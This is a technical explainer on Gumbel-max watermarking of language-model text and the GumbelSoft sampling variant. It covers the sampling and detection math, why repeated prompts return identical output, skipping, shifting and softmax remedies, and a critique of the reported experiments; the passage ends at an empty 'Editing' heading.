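# GumbelSoft: why Gumbel-max text watermarks repeat themselves, and how to restore variety

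## How a Gumbel-max watermark works, and why the same prompt returns the same text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the output of a language model. The company that runs the model adds the signal as the model writes, and anyone with the matching secret key can test for it later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised one of the best-known designs, the Gumbel-max watermark, in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. On average, it doesn't change how likely the model is to choose any word. But it also makes the model give the same answer, word for word, when a user repeats a question.

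Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GumbelSoft*, traced this repetition to two deterministic steps, computing the random-looking numbers and choosing each word from them. They tried three ways of adding randomness and recommended one, GumbelSoft, which draws each word from a softmax instead of always taking the highest-scoring word.

### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the GPT models of 2022 had about 100,000 of them to choose from. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits lᵢ into probabilities:

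pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

The server then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature, the choice usually involves some chance, which is why a chatbot tends to answer the same question differently on different days.

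The watermark changes how a server generates the random numbers it uses to draw tokens. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, posted in November 2022, Aaronson proposed replacing them with the output of a cryptographic function whose key only OpenAI holds. Nobody can tell this output from random numbers without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute the numbers and check whether a text follows them more closely than chance would predict. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

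OpenAI never deployed the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in late 2025, Aaronson says one of the company's worries was that customers who disliked watermarking would leave for a competitor. The "Gumbel Softmax Scheme" he describes there is his original watermark, not the GumbelSoft variant of Fu and colleagues.

The server hashes the secret key together with the last h tokens of the text so far. This produces a noise vector, with one number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. (Fu and colleagues call this vector the "watermark key", though it changes at every step and the secret key does not.) The window h is small. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that he was working with runs of five tokens, including the new one. A longer window makes the watermark harder to notice, because the same run of tokens seldom comes up twice. It also makes the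 watermark more fragile, because changing one word changes the noise vector for every position whose window contains it. Aaronson's rule of thumb was to estimate that an editor will change one word in K, and keep the runs shorter than K.

### The rule for choosing a token

The server now has a probability pᵢ and a number uᵢ for each token. Aaronson's rule is to choose the token with the largest value of uᵢ raised to the power 1/pᵢ. Taking logarithms leaves the winner unchanged, so the rule is usually written

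choose argmax (log uᵢ / pᵢ)

where "argmax" means the token for which the expression is largest. An improbable token has a large 1/pᵢ, and so needs a uᵢ very close to 1 to have any hope of winning.

Fu and colleagues write the rule in another way. They convert each uᵢ into gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). If uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, then gᵢ follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many measurements. Then they add this noise to the logits:

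choose argmax (lᵢ + gᵢ)

This is the Gumbel-max trick, a sampling method much older than language models. The two rules always pick the same token, and a line of algebra is enough to see it. The logit lᵢ differs from log pᵢ only by a constant that is the same for every token, so it makes no difference to the winner if log pᵢ stands in its place. And

log pᵢ + gᵢ = log pᵢ − log(−log uᵢ) = −log(−log uᵢ / pᵢ)

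The right-hand side is largest when −log uᵢ / pᵢ is smallest, which is to say when log uᵢ / pᵢ is largest.

Suppose the text so far is "My favourite fruit is the", and the model assigns probability 0.5 to apple, 0.3 to pear and 0.2 to fig. The hash returns u = (0.4, 0.7, 0.9).

| Token | p | u | log u / p | g | log p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.83 | 0.09 | −0.61 |
| pear | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.19 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
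| fig | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.53 | 2.25 | 0.64 |

The third token, fig, ranks highest in both columns because its number was high, even though it was the least probable of the three.

On average, this doesn't favour figs, because each token i is chosen with probability pᵢ. If uᵢ is uniform, then −log uᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of one per minute. Dividing by pᵢ stretches the wait so that the rate becomes pᵢ, and the token with the shortest wait wins. The probability density for token i finishing its wait at time t, before all the others, is pᵢ exp(−pᵢt) multiplied by exp(−pⱼt) for every other token j. Since the token probabilities sum to 1, this product is pᵢ exp(−t), and integrating it over all times t gives pᵢ. Fu and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix by integrating Gumbel densities.

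So, over many secret keys, fig wins 20% of the time, as it would in an ordinary draw. Researchers call a watermark with this property distortion-free, or unbiased. This strong guarantee about quality is why they expect little change in perplexity, the usual rough measure of how good a text is. Perplexity is based on how unlikely the text is under a reference model, and lower values count as better. Fu and colleagues used a larger model from the same family as the reference. But the guarantee holds only on average over keys, and an operator has one key. Under that key, after those particular words, the probability of fig is 100%.

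### Detection

The detector needs the text and the secret key, but not the prompt or the model. It runs the same hash over each window of h tokens, rebuilds the noise vector, and looks up the number for the token that came next. These numbers are effectively random, uniform between 0 and 1, in text written without the key, but they tend to be higher in watermarked text because tokens with high numbers were more likely to be chosen.

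The last step is to turn the numbers into a score. Aaronson uses −log(1 − u) for each token, which Fu and colleagues call the Exponential score. On unwatermarked text, its mean and variance are both 1. Fu and colleagues propose an alternative, the Logits-Addition score, which is the Gumbel noise g of the chosen token. On unwatermarked text, its mean is 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ) and its variance is π²/6, or about 1.64. In the fruit example, u is 0.9, so the Exponential score is 2.30 and the Logits-Addition score is 2.25.

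The two scores are nearly equal when u is close to 1, but they differ when u is close to 0. A token with u = 0.01 has a score of 0.01 under Aaronson's Exponential method and −1.53 under Logits-Addition. A token that goes against the noise therefore adds almost nothing to the Exponential score, but it counts as evidence against a watermark under Logits-Addition.

To judge a whole text of T tokens, Fu and colleagues average the Logits-Addition scores and standardise the result:

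S = (√(6T) / π) × (mean score − 0.577)

On unwatermarked text of reasonable length, S approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, by the central limit theorem. A detector that flags any text with S above 2.33 will therefore wrongly flag about one unwatermarked text in a hundred. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta built on the same scheme, that the sum of T Exponential scores on unwatermarked text follows a gamma distribution exactly. With Aaronson's score, an operator can therefore set the false-alarm rate without approximation, even for short texts.

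Any threshold trades false alarms against misses. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen watermarked text above a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

### How much signal a token carries

How far above 0.577 does the mean score rise in watermarked text? Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues answers for a single token. If the chosen token had probability p, its expected score is 0.577 − log p. The proof in their appendix contains more than the theorem takes from it. It shows that the noise of the chosen token has the distribution function

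F(x) = exp(−exp(−x) / p)

An ordinary Gumbel variable has the distribution function exp(−exp(−x)). Dividing exp(−x) by p is the same as replacing x with x + log p, so the chosen token's noise is an ordinary Gumbel variable shifted right by −log p.

Given the token's probability, the variance of its score is therefore exactly π²/6, or about 1.64, the same as without a watermark. Theorem 1 gives only a loose upper bound on this variance, about 6.4 at p = 0.5 and more than 1,600 at p = 0.9. The model picks each token with probability pᵢ, and the score gains −log pᵢ when it does, so the average gain per token is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is the entropy of the model's distribution, the standard measure of uncertainty about the next token.

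Fu and colleagues doubted the relevance of a link between Aaronson's score and a quantity they call empirical entropy, so they wanted a score without that link. Yet their own score tracks entropy exactly. For Aaronson's score, Sander and colleagues prove that the gain is at least 0.645 times the entropy. In practice, the two scores perform similarly. For the fruit distribution, whose entropy is 1.03 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), the average gain per token is 0.80 standard deviations with the Logits-Addition score and 0.78 with the Exponential one.

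Most text is more predictable than a choice of favourite fruit. Aaronson's example on AXRP was the phrase "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. If the remaining 1% all went to one other word, the entropy would be 0.056 nats. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no entropy, except perhaps in the spacing, and so leaves almost no room for a watermark.

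By the formula for S, the expected value of S at T = 100 tokens is 7.8 times the average entropy. At 0.5 nats per token it is about 3.9, well above a threshold of 2.33. At 0.1 nats it is about 0.8, and the detector will miss most such texts. If S has a standard deviation of about 1 in watermarked text too, the AUROC falls from 0.997 to 0.71. S grows only with the square root of T, so the 0.1-nat text needs 2,500 tokens to reach 3.9. A fivefold drop in entropy thus requires 25 times as many tokens, which agrees with the theorem Aaronson announced for his own score, that the number of tokens needed grows as one over the entropy squared.

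In theory, a better test could detect the watermark from far fewer tokens than the statistic S needs. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) proves that every distortion-free watermark yields the same amount of statistical information per token, equal to the entropy. No detector can exceed this limit, and reaching it generally requires the model's own probabilities, which a detector seldom has. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) derives the corresponding minimum length. At 0.1 nats per token, and with a 1% chance of error in each direction, any detector needs at least about 32 tokens, while S needs roughly 3,600.

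A better score can close part of this gap. Lattimore, a researcher at Google DeepMind, shows that when a test sums scores with exponentially thin tails, the required text length must grow as one over the entropy squared. Aaronson's score and the Gumbel distribution both have such tails, so the argument covers both. He proposes a heavier-tailed score, one over the square root of 1 − u with a cap, and proves it nearly optimal among tests that don't use the model, if the next-token distributions are independent draws from a common source. With this score, the required length grows roughly as one over the entropy when every token is a lopsided choice between the same two options.

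Then he tried the new score on real language, and it did slightly worse than Aaronson's. He suspects this is due to the constants and logarithmic factors that the proofs leave out. The structure of real text may also matter, because his bounds give the new score no advantage when most tokens are nearly certain and a few are highly uncertain.

Other tests have improved on Aaronson's simple sum, slightly when the model has real choices to make and more when it does not. He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, used classical tests that compare the whole distribution of the u values with a uniform one, instead of summing a score. They averaged their results over three open models completing web text. At a temperature of 0.7 and a length of 400 tokens, the best existing detector missed 0.7% of Gumbel-max texts and a chi-squared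 test missed 0.2%. At a temperature of 0.3, where entropy is low, the figures were 15.1% and 2.9%. Much of the improvement at 0.3 comes from phrases that models repeat at low temperature, which leave a pattern in the u values that the classical tests can detect.

### Why the same prompt returns the same text

In the fruit example, the model computes the same logits each time a user sends the prompt. The server hashes the secret key together with the last h tokens, which at the start of a response come from the prompt, so the noise vector is also the same, u = (0.4, 0.7, 0.9). The server adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total, which is fig each time.

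When the user sends the prompt again, the model picks "fig" again, because no step of the calculation has changed. The context for the second token is then also the same, so the logits and noise vector match and the model picks the same second token. This continues to the end of the response. Fu and colleagues attribute the repetition to two deterministic functions: the pseudorandom function, which turns key and context into noise, and what they call the decoder, which turns logits and noise into a token. In an ordinary language model, the final draw of each token is the only random step, and the watermark replaces it with a deterministic calculation.

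Raising the temperature does not stop the repetition. It flattens the probabilities, so a different token may win, but that token will then win every time. The watermark and temperature zero are both deterministic, but they choose tokens differently. With these three probabilities, a server at temperature zero would always output apple. The watermarked server outputs fig here, but might output apple or pear after a different sentence. Each of its responses, taken alone, is as varied as one from ordinary sampling.

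Fu and colleagues measure the repetition with Self-BLEU. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words two texts share. Self-BLEU uses it to compare each response to a prompt with the other responses to the same prompt. A score of 1 means the responses are identical, and lower scores mean more variety. When the researchers sent each test prompt 50 times with the unmodified watermark, the Self-BLEU was 1.000.

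Different prompts usually produce different texts. A new prompt changes the logits and usually the last h tokens, so the hash returns fresh noise. Even two prompts that end in the same h tokens can lead to different words. Suppose u is again (0.4, 0.7, 0.9), but an earlier sentence about cider has changed the probabilities to 0.9 for apple, 0.08 for pear and 0.02 for fig. Then (log u)/p is −1.02, −4.46 and −5.27, so apple wins. The two texts now contain different words, so their noise vectors diverge too. An operator who looked only at answers to a thousand different questions would not see the repetition, which appears when someone presses "regenerate" or asks for ten slogans by sending one request ten times.

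This repetition also qualifies the claim that users cannot detect the watermark. On AXRP, Aaronson said that telling watermarked output from ordinary output would require breaking the pseudorandom function. That is fair for a single response, as long as no noise vector repeats within it. But a user who can repeat a prompt can detect the watermark without breaking the function, because two long, identical answers at a normal temperature reveal it.

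Aaronson knew about the determinism. In the same interview, he suggested that anyone who did not want it could mix watermarked generation with normal generation. This would restore some true randomness, though the watermark would be "smaller, but still present".

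## Three ways to restore variety: skipping, shifting and softmax sampling

Aaronson's idea of mixing watermarked and normal generation is one of three remedies that Fu and colleagues tried. All three add true randomness to a deterministic calculation. Skipping and softmax sampling randomise the choice of token, while shifting randomises the noise vector but still chooses the token deterministically. The detector has no record of the random draws, and how much this weakens the signal depends on the remedy.

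### Skipping

Before each token, the server tosses a biased coin. With probability d it ignores the noise vector and draws the token from the model's own probabilities, as an ordinary server would. Otherwise it takes the token with the highest log p + g. In the fruit example, where the watermark alone always picks fig, a skip rate of d = 0.1 gives fig 92% of the time, apple 5% and pear 3%. (Fig gets 90% from the watermark and another 2% from skips that happen to land on it.)

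One different token usually changes the rest of a response, because it alters both the logits and the next few noise vectors. Two responses to the same prompt therefore share an opening and then diverge, and how soon they do depends on the text. At the fruit step, they pick different tokens about 15% of the time, but after "The ball rolls down the", even a skip nearly always produces "hill".

The detector is unchanged and still runs in one pass. It cannot identify the tokens the server skipped, so it averages over all of them. The noise did not affect the choice of a skipped token, so that token's expected score is 0.577, the same as in unwatermarked text. If the server skips a fraction d of the tokens, the average gain per token falls from the entropy H to (1 − d)H, and the expected value of S falls in the same proportion. To restore the expected value of S, a text has to be 1/(1 − d)² times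 as long, which is 1.23 times at a skip rate of 10% and 2.8 times at 40%.

Skipping keeps the watermark distortion-free. A skip picks token i with probability pᵢ, and so does the watermark on average. Tossing a coin to choose between them therefore preserves that probability, as long as the toss is independent of the noise.

### Shifting

In the second remedy, the server picks a random whole number r and rotates the noise vector by r places, so each token gets the number that belonged to the token r places before it. With u = (0.4, 0.7, 0.9), fig wins. Rotating by one place gives (0.9, 0.4, 0.7), and apple wins. Rotating by two gives (0.7, 0.9, 0.4), and pear wins. The rotated numbers are still independent and uniform, so each response, taken alone, remains distortion-free.

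A 2023 watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues had already used a similar idea. It reads its noise from a secret list instead of hashing the context. According to *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark for applications that request several responses at once, the 2023 scheme shifts the list at random for every query, and the detector then searches over the shifts.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the server draws one shift per response rather than a new one for every token, though they do not state which. If there are n possible shifts, a prompt can then have at most n different responses, and someone who sends it 50 times will get duplicates. The chance that a given response has an exact copy among the other 49 is 1 − (1 − 1/n)⁴⁹. For n = 10, 30, 50, 100 and 200, this is 0.99, 0.81, 0.63, 0.39 and 0.22. The Self-BLEU scores they measured on free text completion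 were 0.99, 0.81, 0.63, 0.42 and 0.25. A response with an exact copy scores 1, so the close match suggests that duplicates account for nearly all of the measured overlap.

The detector works because each response uses a single shift. It rebuilds the noise vectors, rotates all of them by the same r, and computes S. It repeats this for every possible r and keeps the highest S. If the shift changed at every token, the detector could find an r that matches almost any token to a high number. When the text is watermarked, the correct shift recovers the full signal, which skipping would dilute.

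Unwatermarked text also gets n chances to exceed the threshold. Each wrong shift yields a value of S that is roughly a fresh draw from a standard bell curve, and the largest of 200 such draws averages about 2.75. A typical human-written text would therefore exceed the old threshold of 2.33. To hold false alarms at 1%, the operator must raise the threshold to 3.09 for ten shifts and about 3.89 for 200. Guo and colleagues give the 3.09 figure for a detector that tries ten secret keys, which is the same statistical problem.

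Skipping shrinks S by a proportion, while shifting raises the detection threshold by a fixed amount, so which one hurts detection more depends on how strong the signal was. Take 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each, where the expected S is 3.9. If S has a standard deviation of about 1, the original detector catches about 94% of such texts. With 200 shifts it catches about half, and a skip rate of 40% has almost the same effect. By a rule that Guo and colleagues derive for two other remedies, skipping hurts detection less than shifting when the skip rate d times S is smaller than the rise in the threshold. For a longer text with an expected S of 10, skipping has to stay below about 16% to beat 200 shifts, though at that strength either remedy leaves the watermark easy to detect.

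### Softmax sampling: GumbelSoft

The third remedy, and the one Fu and colleagues recommend, keeps the noise vector as it is and loosens the rule for picking the winner. GumbelSoft's generator takes a prompt, a model, the secret key and a softmax temperature τ, which is separate from the model's own sampling temperature. For each new token it does the following:

1. Compute the logits l from the prompt and the tokens so far.
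2. Hash the secret key and the last h tokens into a vector g of Gumbel noise.
3. Draw the next token at random from softmax((l + g)/τ).
4. Add the token to the text, and return to step 1 until the response is complete.

Only step 3 is new. The detector is the same as for Logits-Addition. It rebuilds g, computes S from the noise of the tokens in the text, and reports a watermark if S exceeds a threshold. It makes one pass over the text and doesn't need a search or the value of τ.

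In the fruit example, log p + g was −0.61 for apple, −0.17 for pear and 0.64 for fig. Dividing by τ = 0.3 stretches these to −2.02, −0.58 and 2.14, and the softmax turns them into chances of 1.4%, 6.1% and 92.4%. A larger τ stretches them less, so at τ = 1 fig's chance drops to 58%.

GumbelSoft picks fig about as often as 10% skipping does, but the two methods tend to pick different tokens the other 8% of the time. Skipping samples from the model's probabilities, so it most often picks apple, whose noise is only 0.09. GumbelSoft ranks tokens by probability and noise together, so it most often picks pear, whose noise of 1.03 puts it ahead of apple. The tokens that replace fig have an average score of 0.85 under GumbelSoft and 0.44 under skipping. The average in unwatermarked text is 0.577, so in this example GumbelSoft's replacements still count as evidence for the watermark, while skipping's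 count slightly against it.

This won't happen at every step. If an improbable token ranks first because of its high noise, the runner-up may be a probable token with ordinary noise. But an improbable token needs high noise even to come second. Fu and colleagues report the same tendency in GumbelSoft, where tokens that differ from the original rule's choice have comparatively high scores.

The softmax operates on log p + g, and using Aaronson's expression, log u / p, instead would change the probabilities. Both expressions always put the tokens in the same order, but a softmax also depends on the gaps between their scores, which differ. Applied to log u / p at τ = 0.3, it would give fig 89.1%, pear 9.8% and apple 1.1%. The two forms of the original watermark are therefore interchangeable only when the server takes the top token instead of sampling.

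### What the softmax does to the model's probabilities

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical analysis covers only the Logits-Addition watermark, not GumbelSoft. The missing part needs little more than a second use of the Gumbel-max trick. (The derivation that follows is not in their paper.)

Drawing from the softmax of any list of scores is equivalent to adding fresh Gumbel noise to the scores and taking the largest. So step 3 of the generator is equivalent to

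choose argmax ((l + g)/τ + g′)

where g′ is a second noise vector, truly random and unrelated to the secret key. Multiplying everything by τ doesn't change the winner, which gives

choose argmax (l + g + τg′)

As τ approaches 0, the second noise term vanishes and the original watermark returns. For any larger τ, the total noise g + τg′ has variance (1 + τ²)π²/6, which is greater than the π²/6 of the standard Gumbel noise with which the trick reproduces the model's probabilities. The extra variance makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. Averaged over secret keys, the output distribution is therefore generally flatter than p, so GumbelSoft is not distortion-free.

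Grouping the terms as (l + τg′) + g shows that GumbelSoft is the original watermark applied to a model whose logits have random noise τg′ added before every token. The average probability of each token is therefore the average of softmax(l + τg′). The original watermark's score gain per token equals, on average, the entropy of the model's distribution, so GumbelSoft's average gain is the average entropy of the noisy distribution.

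Suppose there are only two candidates, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Numerical integration gives these averages:

| Method | Likely token | Unlikely token | Average gain in score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original watermark | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | 0.890 | 0.110 | 0.333 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 0.873 | 0.127 | 0.341 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 1 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.339 |
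| Skipping, d = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.293 |
| Skipping, d = 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.195 |

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) had already obtained the τ = 1 value, 0.816, in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, using a sampler identical to GumbelSoft at that setting. Guo and colleagues likewise class GumbelSoft as the only scheme in their comparison that is not distortion-free for a single response.

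At τ = 0.3 the distortion in this example is only one percentage point, but it is larger in relative terms for rarer tokens. When a very improbable token competes with one dominant token, its average probability grows by a factor that approaches πτ / sin(πτ), which is a 16% increase at τ = 0.3 and a 57% increase at τ = 0.5. Two equally probable tokens stay equally probable at any τ because the extra noise affects both in the same way.

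The last column shows that GumbelSoft makes the signal slightly stronger, even though it adds randomness that the detector cannot reconstruct. This happens because the added randomness usually makes a lopsided distribution less lopsided, which gives the watermark more entropy to use. With two tokens, a small amount of randomness raises the average entropy if the likelier token has a probability above about 82%, and lowers it otherwise. In the three-way fruit example, where the model was already quite uncertain, τ = 0.3 reduces the average signal by about 4%. Skipping at 10% reduces it by 10% in every case.

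This seems to weaken the case for GumbelSoft over skipping a little, because part of the signal GumbelSoft keeps comes from text that is more random than the model's own probabilities would produce. An operator who has promised customers that the watermark leaves those probabilities intact can't keep that promise with GumbelSoft at any τ above zero. Skipping would keep it, but detection would need longer texts.

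## What the experiments showed about variety, detection, quality and editing

Fu and colleagues tested the three remedies on two tasks, using two seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023. The base model, Llama2-7b, continued news articles from C4, a collection of web text, given the first 50 words of each. The chat version, Llama2-7b-chat, answered questions from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for training chatbots. The results date from 2024, and both models are small by current standards.

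To test detection, the researchers generated a watermarked and an unwatermarked text for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and scored 100 tokens of each text. To test variety, they sent 20 other prompts per task 50 times each and let the responses run to 256 tokens. They picked prompts that leave the model a lot of choice, so ordinary questions would probably get more repetitive answers, with higher Self-BLEU scores than those below.

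The GumbelSoft paper reports negligible variance across five runs of each experiment, which is hard to reconcile with its own tables. They list skipping and shifting twice, once with Aaronson's Exponential score and once with the Logits-Addition score. The score matters only at detection, so each remedy should have the same Self-BLEU and perplexity in both entries. Instead, Self-BLEU differs by up to 0.03 on questions and 0.05 on news text, and perplexity on news text differs by up to 0.4. Gaps between remedies that are smaller than these could easily be due to chance.

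### Answering questions

The table below shows the results on questions with each remedy at its most varied setting. The last column gives the share of watermarked answers the detector misses when it wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked ones.

| Method | Self-BLEU | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original watermark | 1.000 | 0.908 | 57.9% |
| Skipping, d = 0.4 | 0.691 | 0.810 | 80.8% |
| Shifting, 200 shifts | 0.694 | 0.642 | 91.7% |
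| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.912 | 57.1% |

The three remedies produce about the same variety, but only GumbelSoft keeps the AUROC of the original watermark. The theory in the previous section predicts most of this. If S has a standard deviation of 1, an AUROC of 0.908 implies an average S of about 1.9 in watermarked answers, which corresponds to only 0.24 nats of entropy per token. Skipping 40% of the tokens should cut that average to about 1.1 and the AUROC to 0.79, close to the measured 0.81. Shifting does worse because a search over 200 shifts requires a higher threshold, which few answers with so little signal reach.

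GumbelSoft's AUROC is slightly higher than the original's at every τ tested on this task. This is consistent with the calculation that a little extra randomness strengthens the signal when the model is nearly certain. But with 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unwatermarked texts, an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a rise of 0.004 is too small to be evidence of an improvement.

In the published abstract, Fu and colleagues say that GumbelSoft beats the two other variants by 0.1 to 0.3 in AUROC when diversity is high. The table supports this, with leads of 0.10 over skipping and 0.27 over shifting. The lead over skipping is much smaller when an operator needs less variety. Skipping at a rate of 10% gives a Self-BLEU of 0.823 and an AUROC of 0.887, while GumbelSoft at τ = 0.2 gives 0.803 and 0.910.

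GumbelSoft's lead over its closest relative, which applies the softmax to Aaronson's expression log u / p and detects with his Exponential score, is also small. At τ = 0.5 this variant has a Self-BLEU of 0.736 and an AUROC of 0.898. GumbelSoft reaches nearly the same variety at τ = 0.3, with a Self-BLEU of 0.745 and an AUROC of 0.911. The AUROC difference of 0.013 probably isn't due to chance alone, since GumbelSoft scores higher at all four temperatures tested. So most of the advantage on questions comes from sampling with a softmax, and little comes from the score that Fu and colleagues introduced.

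None of these detectors works well on short answers from this chat model. At τ = 0.3 and a 1% false-alarm rate, GumbelSoft misses 81% of watermarked answers at 40 tokens, 72% at 60 and 57% at 100. To catch 99% of the watermarked 100-token answers, an operator would have to accept false alarms on 70% of the unwatermarked ones. Longer answers would help, since S would roughly double at 400 tokens, but the experiments didn't test answers longer than 100 tokens.

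### Continuing news articles

On news text the ranking changes, because every variant of every remedy has an AUROC of at least 0.998 and the methods can be separated only by variety and perplexity. The unwatermarked continuations have a perplexity of 11.58, or about 2.4 nats per token. If the model's own entropy was near that, S would average about 19 at 100 tokens, and a remedy could lose much of the signal without visibly affecting detection.

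| Method | Self-BLEU | Distinct pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original watermark | 1.000 | 0.014 | 10.95 |
| Skipping, d = 0.1 | 0.227 | 0.633 | 11.42 |
| Skipping, d = 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.733 | 11.84 |
| Skipping, d = 0.4 | 0.087 | 0.788 | 11.96 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.2 | 0.227 | 0.581 | 11.31 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.608 | 11.82 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.4 | 0.121 | 0.661 | 12.83 |
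| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.699 | 14.14 |

(The skipping rows are the ones with Aaronson's score. "Distinct pairs" is the number of different two-token sequences divided by the total number, so higher means more variety.)

Up to τ = 0.3, GumbelSoft and skipping add variety at about the same perplexity. Above that, only GumbelSoft's perplexity rises. Skipping at 40% gives at least as much variety as GumbelSoft at τ = 0.5, with a perplexity of 11.96 instead of 14.14. At a 1% false-alarm rate, skipping misses 0.5% of watermarked texts and GumbelSoft misses 0.1%, a difference few operators would notice. Fu and colleagues call GumbelSoft Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative improves on one measure without losing on another. On news text, that is true only because of this small difference in detection.

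The rise in perplexity is expected from GumbelSoft's wider noise. When one token dominates, this noise boosts a very rare token by 7% at τ = 0.2, 32% at τ = 0.4 and 57% at τ = 0.5. Measured perplexity also climbs faster as τ increases, from 2% above that of unwatermarked text at τ = 0.3 to 11% above at τ = 0.4 and 22% above at τ = 0.5. Skipping doesn't change the average probabilities, and its perplexity is only slightly above 11.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

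Perplexity is an awkward measure of quality here because text with the original watermark scores 10.95, better than unwatermarked text. One possible reason is looping. Sander and colleagues point out in *TextSeal* that when a run of tokens recurs, the original watermark reuses the same noise and can get stuck repeating the same continuation. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low even when its quality is poor.

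The perplexity figures are even less informative on questions. GumbelSoft's are 2.34, 2.03, 2.17 and 2.22 as τ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the mildest setting has the highest perplexity, which the wider noise can't explain. Fu and colleagues put little weight on perplexity for this task because the chat model is so predictable that every scheme scores low.

### How close this comes to ordinary variety

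Fu and colleagues did not report a Self-BLEU for ordinary, unwatermarked sampling, so neither table has one. Their evidence that a remedy restores variety comes only from comparing it with a watermark that repeats itself exactly, and any randomness would improve on that.

The shifting results allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, of how similar ordinary samples are to each other. Two responses with different shifts use different noise for each likely token, so they should differ about as much as two ordinary samples. With 200 shifts, about 22% of responses are duplicates and score 1. The average on questions is 0.69, so the remaining 78% must score about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for news text.

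By this estimate, GumbelSoft at τ = 0.5 restores roughly four fifths of the variety lost to exact repetition on questions (0.68, where ordinary sampling would give about 0.6), and more than nine tenths on news text. The high Self-BLEU scores on questions are then mostly due to the chat model, which tends to produce similar answers each time, with or without a watermark.

### Other watermarks

Fu and colleagues also compared GumbelSoft, at τ = 0.3, with three rival designs from 2023:

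- KGW, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, uses the hash to mark some of the vocabulary as "green" and raises the logits of those tokens. The detector counts green tokens. Here 10% of the vocabulary was green, and each green logit rose by 2.
- ITS is a version of the Kuditipudi watermark. Each entry in its secret list holds a random ordering of the vocabulary and a random number between 0 and 1. The server adds up token probabilities in that order and picks the token at which the total reaches the number. The detector checks whether each token's place in the ordering is close to the number.
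- DiPmark, by Wu and colleagues, shuffles the vocabulary with the hash, removes the first 45% of the probability in that order and doubles the last 45%. The detector counts tokens from the later half of the shuffled vocabulary.

These are the AUROC scores at 100 tokens, with a last column for news text after a paraphrasing test:

| Scheme | Questions | News text | News text, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
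| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | 0.911 | 1.000 | 0.770 |
| Original watermark, Exponential score | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| KGW | 0.754 | 0.997 | 0.632 |
| ITS | 0.665 | 0.994 | 0.649 |
| DiPmark | 0.646 | 0.988 | 0.589 |

The abstract also says that GumbelSoft outperforms other watermarks of this kind by at least 0.1. On questions, it beats KGW, ITS and DiPmark by that margin, but it beats Aaronson's original by only 0.006. On news text, it doesn't beat any of them by that margin at this length.

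The claim may have been meant to cover only schemes that vary their output, which would exclude the original Gumbel-max scheme. Even so, Fu and colleagues give no Self-BLEU for the other three. KGW and DiPmark draw each token at random, so they don't have the repetition problem and may well produce more variety than GumbelSoft. ITS, as the paper describes it, would repeat itself just as the original does.

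The comparison also tests KGW at only one strength. A larger boost to the green tokens would make the watermark easier to detect but distort the text more. KGW's perplexity on news text was already 14.22, the worst in the comparison. Fu and colleagues contrast this with GumbelSoft's 11.82, which was measured at τ = 0.3. At τ = 0.5, which gave GumbelSoft its best variety, its perplexity was 14.14, practically the same as KGW's. An operator has to choose one τ, and so can't get both the best variety and the lower perplexity.

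### Quality on specific tasks

An appendix reports two small quality tests on tasks with a measurable result, each with 200 examples and the chat model, although Fu and colleagues say in their limitations that they judged quality by perplexity alone.

In one of two quality tests, the model had to write a sentence containing every word on a list. Unwatermarked sentences included 69.1% of the words on average, and GumbelSoft's included 68.7%. Results varied so much between examples that each average has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test would not have detected a modest loss of quality. In the other test, the model summarised news stories, and the researchers measured how similar each summary was in meaning to a reference. GumbelSoft scored 0.650 and unwatermarked text 0.619. Watermarking isn't expected to improve summaries, so the 0.03 gain is mainly noise in the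 test.

These tests rule out a collapse in quality but little else. They also seem to have used τ = 0.3, the setting Fu and colleagues give for comparisons with other schemes, so they don't cover the values of τ at which perplexity rises.

### Editing

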